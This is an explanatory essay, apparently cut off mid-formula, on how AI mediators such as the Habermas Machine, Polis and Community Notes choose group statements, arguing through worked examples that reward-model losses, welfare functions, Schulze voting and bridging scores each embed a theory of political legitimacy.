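# Training objectives of AI mediators as implicit theories of legitimacy

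## What does an AI mediator optimise, and what would make its result legitimate?

An AI mediator takes the opinions of a group and produces one or more statements meant to represent the group's views. Researchers have proposed using them in citizens' assemblies, public consultations and social media, and in smaller bodies such as school boards and neighbourhood associations. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to write common-ground statements for small groups. Some mediators do not aim for a single shared text. *Habermolt* (2026) discusses the Habermas Machine alongside Polis, a platform that groups participants by how they vote, and research on choosing a short set of statements that proportionally represents a range of opinions.

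When people disagree, several statements usually have some claim to represent the group, and the mediator's objective is the rule used to choose among them. This technical choice also bears on an old question in political philosophy, which is what reason people on the losing side of a collective decision have to accept it. Legitimacy is the property of a decision that gives the people bound by it a reason to accept it even when they disagree with it.

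### From opinions to a group statement

The process starts with a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each participant writes a short paragraph with a position and some reasons. A language model (the generative model) uses these paragraphs to write a batch of candidate statements that word and combine the opinions in different ways. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 as an example batch size.

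Next the mediator needs to know how far each person endorses each candidate statement. This can come from real votes or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how far a person who wrote one thing would agree with another. Large platforms often mix the two, because nobody will vote on a thousand statements. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) describes how Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, has each participant vote on a few of the other participants' opinions and uses a statistical model to fill in the missing votes.

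Either way, the output is a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, which the objective turns into a result. It may use a social welfare function, which combines the individual agreement scores for a statement into one group score, such as their sum or the lowest among them. It may instead use a voting rule, which needs only each person's ranking of the statements. The participants then see the winner or a few of the top scorers. In some designs, they write critiques, the generative model revises, and the procedure runs again.

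### Ten people and three statements

A small example shows how much the result depends on the final selection. Ten people have written down their opinions. An analyst puts them in two clusters because six of them, a1 to a6, tend to vote alike, as do the other four, b1 to b4. The mediator has three candidate statements and knows exactly who approves of each.

| Statement | Who approves | Total | Share of cluster a | Share of cluster b |
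|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | a1 to a6, b1 | 7 | 100% | 25% |
| Q | a4 to a6, b1, b2, b4 | 6 | 50% | 75% |
| R | b1 to b4 | 4 | 0% | 100% |

If the objective is the highest total endorsement, P wins with seven approvals.

Suppose instead that the objective is bridging, which scores a statement by its support across groups that usually disagree. This can be computed as the statement's lowest approval share in any group, which Hafid and colleagues use as their measure of consensus. P's lowest share is 25%, Q's is 50% and R's is zero, so Q wins even though more people approve of P.

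The mediator might also be free to return a slate, a small set of statements presented together as the result. Say the slate has two places and the objective is to reach as many people as possible with at least one statement they approve. P with Q reaches nine people and misses b3. Q with R reaches seven and misses a1 to a3. P with R reaches all ten. So the best-covering slate drops Q, the very statement that bridging put on top. (Adding up approvals across the slate would have favoured P with Q, at thirteen approvals against eleven for P with R.)

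These results differ although nobody changed their mind. The bridging result also depends on where the analyst draws the clusters. An analyst who looked more closely at cluster a might split it into a1 to a3 and a4 to a6, since only the latter approve of Q. With the same votes and formula, Q's lowest share then falls to zero while P's stays at 25%, so P wins under bridging.

Coverage differs from proportional representation, though the two are easy to confuse. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, express proportionality as a guarantee to groups of a certain size. With $n$ people and $k$ places on the slate, the basic version, justified representation, requires that in any group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve some common statement, at least one member approves something on the slate. The rationale is that a group needs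 half the population to have a claim on one place out of two. Here $n/k$ is five, and cluster b has four members, so the guarantee does not protect it, however united it is behind R. Coverage selects one slate in this case, but all three possible slates satisfy justified representation, even Q with R, which leaves a1 to a3 with nothing they approve.

### Where an objective enters

In the example, the objective is applied once, at the end, to a table that everyone takes to be correct. In a real mediator, choices made before the stated rule is applied can determine much of the result.

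A statement can win only if the generative model writes it. Without R among the candidates, the best slate would have been P with Q, and b3 would have had nothing. The Habermas Machine's developers trained its generative model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, which presumably tilts the candidates towards what those participants liked. According to Tessler and colleagues, the developers built in no mechanism to make the batch diverse or representative, beyond excluding exact repeats. The questions were also selected. Palomo Hernández points out in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that a language model generated them from a few seed examples, and the designers then removed those likely to draw extremist or offensive replies.

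The reward model's data matter in a similar way. Tessler and colleagues compare the final aggregation to counting votes and the reward model's predictions to casting them. A model that predicts some people's views badly is like a confusing ballot that only those people receive. They mention people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or in other languages as one group at risk. The Habermas Machine's training sample was 2,110 people from a British crowdsourcing site and had too few over-65s, though the system performed equally well on a demographically representative sample. A careful aggregation rule can reduce the effect of such errors, for example by allowing for uncertainty in the predictions, but it cannot fully correct biased predictions.

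The abstract of the original 2024 paper on the Habermas Machine, reproduced in the Living Library's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, gives the goal as "maximizing group approval ratings". A group-level figure like this can look excellent even when a model is wrong about the subgroups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example with two equally large groups. In one group 80% of people prefer option A and in the other 20% do, but a model swaps the two figures. Its prediction for the overall share is still correct, at 50%. Evaluators therefore have to decide whose agreement counts as success, and at what level of detail, before they can say that a mediator works.

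### A training loss as a hidden vote

The least visible of these entry points is the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Developers commonly train reward models on comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two texts. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each text $y$ a score $r(y)$. It assumes that a person prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If people agree apart from some noise, this is ordinary statistical estimation. If they really disagree, a single set of scores has to represent them all, and the fitting procedure determines whose choices the scores override.

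Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, spell out which voting rule this amounts to. Call a text's Borda score its average chance of beating another text drawn at random from the pool of candidates. With unlimited comparisons, and with every text's score free to take any value, Bradley–Terry training ranks texts in exactly the order of their Borda scores. The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, its slope with respect to each text's score is zero, and that condition works out to

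$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sigma(r^{*}(y)-r^{*}(z))\right],$$

where $r^{*}$ stands for the trained scores and $\mathbb{E}_{z}$ for the average over the pool. The right-hand side rises whenever $r^{*}(y)$ rises, so a higher trained score always goes with a higher Borda score. The Borda count is a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century Frenchman, Jean-Charles de Borda, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) had already derived the link for models trained on human feedback. In their review of the wider field, An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat loss functions in general as implicit aggregation rules, with examples from auctions and ranking systems as well as chatbots.

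Suppose ten voters rank three texts. Six rank X above Y above Z, and four rank Y above Z above X. X beats each of the others by six to four, so it averages 60% of the vote. Y gets 40% against X and 100% against Z, so it averages 70%. A reward model trained on these voters' comparisons puts Y first, although a majority prefers X to either alternative. Many developers reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before training. As Halpern and colleagues note, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, even though it looks like removing noise. Copeland's rule ranks texts by the number of majority contests they win, so X comes first.

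The result also depends on which candidates are in the pool. Without Z, X wins under both rules, even though all ten voters rank Z below Y. Language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the pool can depend on how the model happened to generate its candidates, and this will affect a Borda-like score.

How far the theorem applies to AI mediators depends on their design, because it is about one set of scores pooled over everybody. The Habermas Machine has a personalised reward model, which makes a separate prediction for each participant from that participant's own opinion, and it combines the predictions with a voting rule that anyone can inspect. But developers can also build a mediator by prompting a general-purpose chatbot, and companies normally train those partly on pooled comparisons, so the hidden vote is already in the model before the group writes anything.

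### Mediators with no stated rule

Stating no objective and asking a capable model for a fair result leaves the choice to the model, and different models can choose differently. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three language models two users' ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. In the main cases, two established rules disagreed. One picks the option with the highest sum of ratings, and the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest. In one case, the first user rated options C and D 1 and 4, and the second rated them 9 and 4. C has the higher sum (10 against 8), and D has the higher minimum (4 against 1). When told to choose a reasonable way of combining the ratings themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

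With no instruction about how to weigh the two users, the models still chose one option in 93% to 98% of such cases. On randomly generated ratings, GPT's choice matched the highest sum 95.5% of the time, Qwen's 59.2% and Claude's 43.9%. On real film ratings, GPT's figure dropped to 55.6%. All three models applied either rule without error when Du named it, so lack of skill does not explain the differences. Repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8% to 20% of cases, so it would be too strong to say that each model has its own rule. The models still settle the trade-off, but by a standard that nobody chose and that may differ on the next run.

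With free text, the effect can lean in one direction. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time, on tariff policy and on how AI changes people's lives. Every model's summaries were less representative of people who described their own view as a minority one than of everyone else. Two questions are too few to establish a general rule, but the results show that simply asking for a summary does not guarantee an even-handed one.

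### What would make the result legitimate?

The word "legitimacy" has a descriptive and a normative use. In the descriptive use, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if the people under it believe it is. This is perceived legitimacy. In the normative use, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, it refers to some benchmark of acceptability or justification. Suppose a mediator returns P to the ten people in the first example. The normative question is whether b2, b3 and b4, who do not approve of P, have good reason to let it stand as the group's statement. A survey could help answer the separate question of whether they will in fact put up with it.

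People's sense that a process is legitimate can change even when the decision rule does not. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 crowd-workers on policies such as raising the minimum wage. Some participants used a display that let them hear other people talk about relevant experiences and see a prediction of how much each person would support the policy. All participants were shown decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who had used the display rated the process as more legitimate and reported more trust. The experimenters varied the display and a preliminary interview with an AI, but not how decisions were reached, so the increased acceptance is not evidence that the decision rule was good.

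Normative accounts disagree about where the justification comes from. Instrumentalists hold that a procedure is legitimate so far as it leads to good or correct decisions. Pure proceduralists consider only how a decision was made. They usually argue that people in deep disagreement share no standard for judging outcomes, so a fair procedure is the only thing they could all accept. The philosopher David Estlund objects that flipping a coin is fair too. Drawing one of a mediator's 32 candidates at random would treat all participants alike, yet few people would take the result for the group's view. Proceduralists can answer that democratic procedures, unlike a coin flip, publicly treat people as equals. Mixed accounts require both a fair procedure and results of reasonable quality.

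A mediator's objective resembles a standard for outcomes because it scores statements, but it is also part of a procedure because it fixes how votes count. A utilitarian could choose to maximise endorsement because approval is a rough sign of how much people benefit. Someone who cares only about fair counting, as Kenneth May did in his 1952 defence of majority rule, could choose the same objective without thinking that the winning statement benefits anyone.

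Deliberative democrats also hold that collective decisions owe their legitimacy to public reasoning among free and equal citizens, so it matters how people formed their preferences and how they could justify them to one another. Jürgen Habermas, after whom DeepMind named its system, holds that people must take part in justifying the decisions that bind them and are entitled to expect results of reasonable quality. Endorsement scores record none of the reasoning. Two groups could give identical scores, one after arguing the matter through and the other after filling in a form, and a deliberative democrat would not consider the results equally legitimate. Rounds of critique bring a mediator somewhat closer to this ideal, although participants in the Habermas Machine's protocol never interact directly.

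The thesis that an objective is an implicit theory of legitimacy builds on these points. Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine's design embeds a narrow idea of deliberative democracy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument as saying that optimisation targets, training data and aggregation methods each encode some view of what deliberation should accomplish. An objective ranks the possible statements, and where people disagree, other objectives would rank them differently. Anyone who presents the top-ranked statement as the group's own therefore relies on some reason why this ranking should decide the result, including for people who would have done better under another. Offering P to b2, b3 and b4 as the group's view assumes that greater numbers are reason enough, while offering Q to a1, a2 and a3 assumes that support on both sides of a divide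 can outweigh a larger count.

One reply is that a mediator's output binds nobody. Tessler and colleagues describe the outputs as proposals that participants go on to criticise, refine, and approve or reject. If people use them that way, there is much less to justify. How much less depends on how the statement is used afterwards. One that opens a discussion needs less justification than one that a ministry quotes as the public's view, when readers can no longer see the candidate statements that weren't selected.

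An objective may also be incompatible with some theories of legitimacy without singling out any one theory. Highest endorsement, for example, suits the utilitarian and the fair counter equally well. Many philosophers, from John Locke onwards, have based legitimacy on consent. If the ten people had all agreed beforehand to abide by bridging over the clusters a and b, then a1, a2 and a3 would have a reason to accept Q that depends little on the merits of bridging.

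## What does maximising endorsement assume?

In the ten-person example, people could only approve of a statement or not, so adding up endorsement gave the same result as counting votes. The two methods can give different results once people can say how strongly they agree. A designer then has to decide whether one person's strong objection can outweigh the mild support of several others. DeepMind's researchers have tried both options. Their 2022 consensus model averaged predicted agreement scores, while the Habermas Machine of 2024 uses only the order in which each person would rank the statements.

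### The 2022 consensus model

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in 746 groups of four or five. Each group saw a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits, and each member had five minutes to write an opinion. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, turned the opinions into candidate statements. Participants then rated the statements on two seven-point scales, one for how much they agreed and one for quality.

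Statements with an average quality score of 6 or more became examples for fine-tuning the generative model, while the agreement ratings were used to train the reward model. Each person rated six statements, which makes 15 pairs, and the reward model learned to predict which statement in a pair that person had rated higher. Its inputs were the question, the two statements and the one opinion that the person had written. It had no information about the rest of the group, so individual preferences had to be combined into a group choice afterwards.

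For a new question, the system generated 16 candidates and returned the one with the highest group score. Bakker and colleagues kept the welfare function separate from the trained models, which let them change it without retraining anything.

The researchers also had to decide whose ratings to learn from. Everyone rated each statement twice, and people whose two sets of ratings differed too much were dropped, about a third of the 1,524 who took part in the training rounds. This is a reasonable precaution against careless clicking, but it also removes people who were genuinely undecided.

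With the average as its objective, the system produced statements that groups preferred to those of versions of Chinchilla that had only been prompted more than 70% of the time. Participants also saw the opinions that the others in their group had written, and they preferred their favourite machine statement to their favourite human opinion 65% of the time, although nobody had written those opinions to win agreement. About half of the questions initially split the group. On 41% of those, a machine statement got at least "somewhat agree" from every member.

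High ratings could mean that the model had learned to write what most British people like. To check, the researchers left some members' opinions out of the input without telling them. Those members agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale, while their quality ratings hardly changed. So the endorsement depended at least partly on what the members themselves had written.

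The best way to judge how much the objective contributed to this success is to compare the full system with the same fine-tuned generator producing one statement without scoring. Participants agreed more with the full system's statements, but the effect was modest. In the same regression, the coefficient was 0.12 for the scoring step and 0.40 for fine-tuning.

### From the average to the worst-off person

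The average is one member of a larger family of welfare functions. Economists have shown that any formula meeting six conditions belongs to it. (One of the conditions is that everybody's score counts in the same way, and another is that narrowing the gap between two people, with their total unchanged, never makes the result worse.) If $u_i$ is person $i$'s agreement score and there are $n$ people, the group score is

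$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{\,p}+u_2^{\,p}+\dots+u_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p},\qquad p=1-\alpha,$$

for any $\alpha\ge 0$ other than 1. The parameter $\alpha$ is the degree of inequality aversion. At $\alpha=0$ the formula is the ordinary average. At $\alpha=1$, where the expression above is undefined, the group score is the $n$th root of the product of all the scores. As $\alpha$ grows, low scores weigh more and more heavily, and in the limit only the lowest score counts.

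In a group of five people, one statement might delight four and appal the fifth, with scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, while another gets a 5 from everyone.

| $\alpha$ | Group score of 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | Group score of 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 5.80 | 5 | First |
| 0.5 | 5.37 | 5 | First |
| 0.8 | 5.02 | 5 | First |
| 1 (product) | 4.74 | 5 | Second |
| 2 | 3.18 | 5 | Second |
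| Infinity (lowest score) | 1 | 5 | Second |

The switch comes when $\alpha$ is about 0.81. Nothing the five people said indicates whether $\alpha$ should be 0.7 or 0.9, so the designer's choice of $\alpha$ determines the outcome here.

The numbering of the scale also matters. Suppose the questionnaire labels the same seven answers 0 to 6. Every score drops by one and the average still favours the first statement by the same margin, but the switch moves from 0.81 to 0.45. The formula is built for quantities with a natural zero, such as income. An agreement scale has none, so a given value of $\alpha$ has no fixed meaning until someone numbers the answers.

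One advantage of multiplying people's scores is that they don't need to share a common unit. If one person's scores are all twice as large as they should be, every statement's product doubles and the order of the statements stays the same. The rule does need a meaningful zero for each person. In the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, which uses the same formula, zero is what a person would have if the talks failed, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a group statement.

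During training, Bakker and colleagues drew $\alpha$ at random from a range of values so that the system would work with many values. For their main results they set it to 0, which gives the average, "for ease of interpretation". Other welfare functions made no reliable difference in their test. They offered the average as a convenient default and did not argue that it was the fairest way to speak for a group.

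### From scores to a ranked election

The Habermas Machine keeps most of this design. A fine-tuned Chinchilla still writes 16 candidates, and a smaller 1.4-billion-parameter reward model still makes predictions from each person's own words. But the machine then converts the predictions into a ranking for each participant and runs a simulated election, according to the 2024 *Science* paper on the system.

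Tessler and colleagues give two reasons for moving from welfare functions to rankings. Welfare functions rest on the "questionable assumption" that one person's strength of preference can be weighed against another's. They may also reward people who overstate how much they like or dislike an option. A ranking doesn't record strength of preference, so it avoids the first problem and one form of the second.

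The election uses the Schulze method, which more than 200 organisations have adopted, including the software project Debian. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) starts from the aim of overruling as few voters as possible. The method compares every pair of statements and counts how many people prefer each one. A statement that beats all the others head to head wins.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose nine people rank statements K, L and M. Four rank them K, L, M, three rank them L, M, K, and two rank them M, K, L. Then K beats L by 6 to 3, L beats M by 7 to 2, and M beats K by 5 to 4, so the majorities form a cycle. Schulze's method resolves the cycle by also using indirect comparisons. It looks at paths, which are chains of statements in which each beats the next, and measures a path's strength by the smallest majority along it. The path from K to M through L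 has majorities of 6 and 7, so its strength is 6. The only path from M back to K is the direct one, with strength 5, so K ranks above M. K also ranks above L, because its direct win has strength 6 and the path from L to K through M has strength 5. K therefore wins, although five of the nine people prefer M to K.

The Schulze method was attractive for language models because it is independent of clones, which means that near-copies of a statement don't reduce its chances of winning. Suppose three of five people prefer a compromise that the generator has worded in three almost identical ways, and the other two prefer a rival statement. If only first choices counted, the three supporters could each vote for a different version, and the rival would win with two votes. Under Schulze, each version beats the rival by 3 to 2, so one of them wins.

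Changing the rule can also reverse the result. Suppose three people give statement F a 5 and statement G a 4, while two others give F a 1 and G a 7.

| Rule | F | G | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.4 | 5.2 | G |
| Lowest score | 1 | 4 | G |
| Head-to-head votes | 3 | 2 | F |

G wins at every value of $\alpha$, but F wins the election because a majority with a mild preference outvotes a minority with an intense one. By moving to rankings, the mediator therefore stopped maximising any welfare function in the family.

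In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, with three or more possible winners, every deterministic voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. In the simulated election, people submit paragraphs instead of ballots, so a manipulator would have to write a misleading opinion and guess how it would affect the predicted ranking. Tessler and colleagues say the machine relies on sincere input, and they expect that some people could learn to manipulate it through repeated use.

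### What the Habermas Machine achieved

The experiments in the *Science* paper involved 5,734 people. Participants ranked the winning statements from several simulated elections and got back the one that won under their real rankings. They then wrote critiques, and the machine produced revised statements for another vote.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to write the group's statement. These mediators had some training and would earn a bonus whenever the group liked their statement best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a clear but modest win over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length.

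A panel of 155 outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's perspective, but found no significant difference in whether they included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that picks winners by majority comparisons.

The critique round complicates this because the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group. The researchers converted every opinion and statement into a vector and measured where it fell on a line from "disagree" to "agree" on the question. They then estimated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best reproduced the position of the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of an average divided group, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers'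 explanation is that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the objectors.

The measure is rough, since a text's position on the line explains only about 41% of the variation in its writer's rating of the issue. Still, it suggests that knowing a mediator's voting rule isn't enough to tell how it treats minorities. The Schulze method gives dissenters no extra weight, but the procedure around it gave them a second chance to influence the text. Participants did not seem to resent the result, since they preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. In a further experiment, revisions that used the critiques did better than revisions that ignored them, so the gain did not come just from making a second attempt.

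*Habermolt*'s platform, where AI agents take part on their users' behalf, also picks the winning statement by the Schulze method. *Habermolt* compares this method with nine other ways of producing a statement, over ten deliberations and with two language models as judges. Both judges rated the Schulze winner the most representative, but it was vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on it. A statement from a single model call with an instruction to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges differed on how much less representative this statement was. With one judge, it beat a plain summary on representativeness 26% of the time, against 62% for the Schulze winner; with the other, the figures were 87% and 93%. A Bradley–Terry tally of the same rankings gave results close to Schulze's, so the vagueness probably comes more from the search for broad support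 than from the voting rule.

### Adding up how strongly people agree

Averaging fits preference utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one that most satisfies people's preferences, counting everyone's equally. Under this theory, the losing side has a reason to accept the result because their objections counted fully and other people's preferences outweighed them. When G wins, the three who prefer F lose one point each, and the other two gain six points each.

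The standard objection is that these points may not be the same size for different people, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show one person's satisfaction to be greater than another's. Bakker and colleagues assumed "for simplicity" that preferences were "cardinal and comparable between participants". A utilitarian can reply that people make such comparisons all the time, as when a family gives the window seat to the child who cares most about it. Refusing to compare also has consequences, because a ranked election in effect treats a faint preference and a desperate one as equal. A scale with worded labels also gives people at least a rough shared sense of what each point means.

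In these mediators, however, the reward model weakens the last reply. It learns from pairs of statements that the same person rated. Adding 3 to every score for one person would leave all its predictions about pairs unchanged, so the training data cannot show whether one person's scores are higher overall than another's. The addition would not change which candidate has the highest average, because every candidate gains the same amount. But it could change which candidate is chosen under any rule with $\alpha$ above zero, because such a rule treats people differently according to how low their scores are.

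Even averaging the scores gives some people more weight than others. The gap between a person's scores for two options shows how confidently the model can predict which they would choose. Someone who writes a clear opinion gets widely spaced scores, while someone who writes a vague one gets scores close together and moves the average less. Rankings remove that inequality but introduce another error, because a prediction barely better than chance counts as much as a confident one.

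Exaggeration can distort an average only so far, because nobody can give a rating above 7 or below 1. If everyone used only the two ends of the scale, the average would amount to a count of approvals. People who keep answering honestly while others exaggerate lose influence over the result.

Maximising endorsement also requires deciding whether to count the preferences people have before mediation or after it. In the 2024 experiments, group agreement (the percentage on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other) rose by about eight points after mediation. It did not change among people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Endorsement can therefore rise either because a statement fits people's existing views better or because their views have moved towards it. The researchers found no link between how often a group saw statements leaning towards the majority and how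 far its members then shifted that way, which is some evidence that the mediator was not simply steering people towards the majority view. But a utilitarian who wants to maximise satisfied preferences still needs a reason to welcome some changes in preferences and distrust others.

### Majority rule as equal respect

The justification for a ranked election starts instead from how a rule treats voters. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* describes two of them. Anonymity means that the rule treats each voter identically, and neutrality means that reversing everyone's preferences reverses the decision. The others are that the rule always gives an answer, which may be a tie, and that one more vote for an option breaks a tie in its favour.

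The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of people on each side matters. If the numbers are equal, swapping the options leaves the count the same, so by neutrality the result must be a tie. One more vote on either side breaks the tie, and further votes on that side cannot undo the win. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority for change is anonymous but not neutral, because it favours the status quo.

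May's theorem does not show why these conditions matter morally. Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), argued that majority voting respects people by giving each person's view the most weight it can have while everyone's views count equally. It also lets them go on disagreeing, since nobody has to play down a sincere view for the sake of consensus. This second point is in tension with building a machine to find consensus. Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), argued that people who disagree about justice need to be able to see that they are treated as equals, and that an equal say in decisions is visible to everyone. On either account, a person who loses a vote has a reason to accept the result, because overriding it would put that person's judgement above everyone else's.

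This argument carries over only partly to the Habermas Machine. The Schulze method is anonymous and neutral, because it uses only the number of people on each side of each comparison. But May's theorem covers two options, and the machine has 16 candidates. When majority preferences form a cycle, as with K, L and M, choosing any winner overrules some majority, so "most people preferred it" is no longer a complete justification. The equal say is also visible only when people actually vote, and the simulated election uses a model's predictions in place of their votes.

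The main objection to majority rule is that it can leave a permanent minority. If the same six people outvote the same four on every question, the four never get what they want, even though their votes count equally. Christiano himself treats this as a limit on the authority of democratic decisions. Many constitutions include supermajority rules or vetoes to protect such minorities, and critics of the Schulze method want to give minorities a comparable power to block statements.

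McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues the opposite, that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other system does. His reason is that this minority is usually suffering under a decision already in force, and it most needs the ability to overturn that decision. If a decision harms 30 people in a body of 100, they need 21 allies to change it under simple majority rule. Under a two-thirds rule they need 37, and the people who benefit from the decision can block them.

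It also matters which minorities the protective rules help, because some rules protect minorities that already have a lot of power. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that a bill of rights protects individuals, while the US Senate's filibuster protects the interests, though arguably not the rights, of legislative minorities.

McGann's argument is strong for legislatures, which vote repeatedly and whose coalitions shift, but it applies less well to mediators. The Habermas Machine's participants had one round of critiques before the statement became final. *Habermolt*'s platform recalculates its result whenever someone edits an opinion, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents it hosts have ever done so. Even if questions could be reopened indefinitely, the four people in the permanent minority would have no allies to win over. A mediator that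 handles each question separately also keeps no record of who lost on earlier ones.

Blocking a group statement also does less harm than blocking a law. When a legislature fails to reach two-thirds, the existing law stays in place, and people may be suffering under it. A mediator that fails to reach its threshold returns no statement. The case against supermajorities is therefore weaker for group statements, at least as long as failing to produce one has no automatic consequences.

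Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, discusses a blunter defence of majority rule, which the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes developed from the work of James Fitzjames Stephen. On this view, if a dominant majority will get its way anyway, the law should let it do so with the least harm. This argument hardly applies to a mediator, since few people would fight over the wording of a group statement.

### Putting the strongest dissenter first

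At the far end of the welfare family, the mediator picks the statement with the highest minimum score. Bakker and colleagues call this Rawlsian, after John Rawls, who argued that inequalities in a society's basic institutions are just only if they benefit its worst-off members as much as possible. The worst-off have the strongest claim to a justification. If no alternative would have left the person at the bottom better off, that person has a reason to accept the arrangement, and everyone else has less to complain about.

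But Rawls was comparing people's prospects over a whole life, measured by liberties, opportunities, income and the like, whereas the formula compares how much people dislike a paragraph. In a discussion of wealth taxes, the "worst-off" participant may well be the richest one in the group. Someone defending the rule needs a different argument, for example that a group should not speak in a member's name in words the member strongly rejects when there is a statement everyone can accept. This is closer to T. M. Scanlon's idea that principles should be ones nobody could reasonably reject, although the formula does not test whether a rejection is reasonable.

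Exaggeration is a far more serious problem when the rule maximises the lowest score than when it maximises the average. A person who gives a 1 to everything except a favourite can force the choice of that favourite, provided nobody else does the same. A utilitarian would also object that the rule will sacrifice any amount of satisfaction among the other members to raise the lowest score by a single point. A moderate value of $\alpha$ can make the rule less extreme, but the designer would again have to choose a number.

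In groups of five the conflict may not come up often. The 2022 system, which selected for the average, also raised the lowest score in the group compared with every baseline. In a consultation with thousands of participants, almost every statement will get a 1 from someone, so the lowest score is no longer useful for comparing statements. A designer who wants to protect dissenters without letting one person's 1 decide the result can use bridging, which divides the participants into a few groups and compares each statement's support in the group that likes it least.

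## What does bridging across clusters assume?

Bridging rewards support across groups that usually disagree. It spread through social media and online consultation, where designers wanted an alternative to ranking posts by clicks. Its advocates say it aims to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides, but the formulas in use measure only whether people on different sides approve of the same text.

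The best-known bridging formulas come from Remesh, Polis and Community Notes, the feature of the social network X that attaches readers' corrections to misleading posts. The formulas differ in what they count as a side and how much one side's dislike can lower a statement's score.

### Remesh and Polis

On Remesh, the organisers usually decide in advance which groups matter. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, grouped Americans by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of group $j$ that agrees with statement $i$, the statement's score across $N$ groups is

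$$b_i=\min(a_{i1},a_{i2},\dots,a_{iN}).$$

Bridging across clusters applies the rule that puts the strongest dissenter first to groups instead of people. One stubborn participant can no longer decide the result, because a single vote barely changes a group's share, but a united group still can.

Polis groups participants by how they vote on short comments, which they mark "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The software places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into two to five clusters. For each comment, it then estimates the chance that a member of each cluster agrees, and multiplies these estimates. It adds one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement to each cluster's votes, so that a comment with only two votes cannot score 100%. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, chose multiplication so that even one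 small group united in opposition can keep a comment from scoring well. It expects the formula to favour comments with 70–80% support in every cluster over comments whose support comes mainly from a couple of large groups.

In the ten-person example, both formulas pick Q, but they can give different results when clusters are very unequal in size. Suppose 1,000 people fall into clusters of 950 and 50. Everyone in the large cluster and 10 people in the small one approve of statement S. In each cluster, 30% approve of statement T, for a total of 300 people. T wins on lowest support, 30% to 20%, although 960 people approve of S. S wins on the product, 0.20 to 0.09. Multiplying lets very strong support in one cluster make up for weak support in another, as long as the weak support isn't close to zero.

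*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) calls the Polis product "largely ad hoc", but it ranks statements as the welfare family does at $\alpha=1$, with clusters in place of individuals. The product arguably suits clusters better than individuals, because a cluster's share of approvals has a natural zero, when nobody in the cluster approves, while an individual's agreement scale has none.

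### Community Notes

Contributors to Community Notes write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful or unhelpful. The system has no clusters. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the feature's earlier name, predict the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n ,$$

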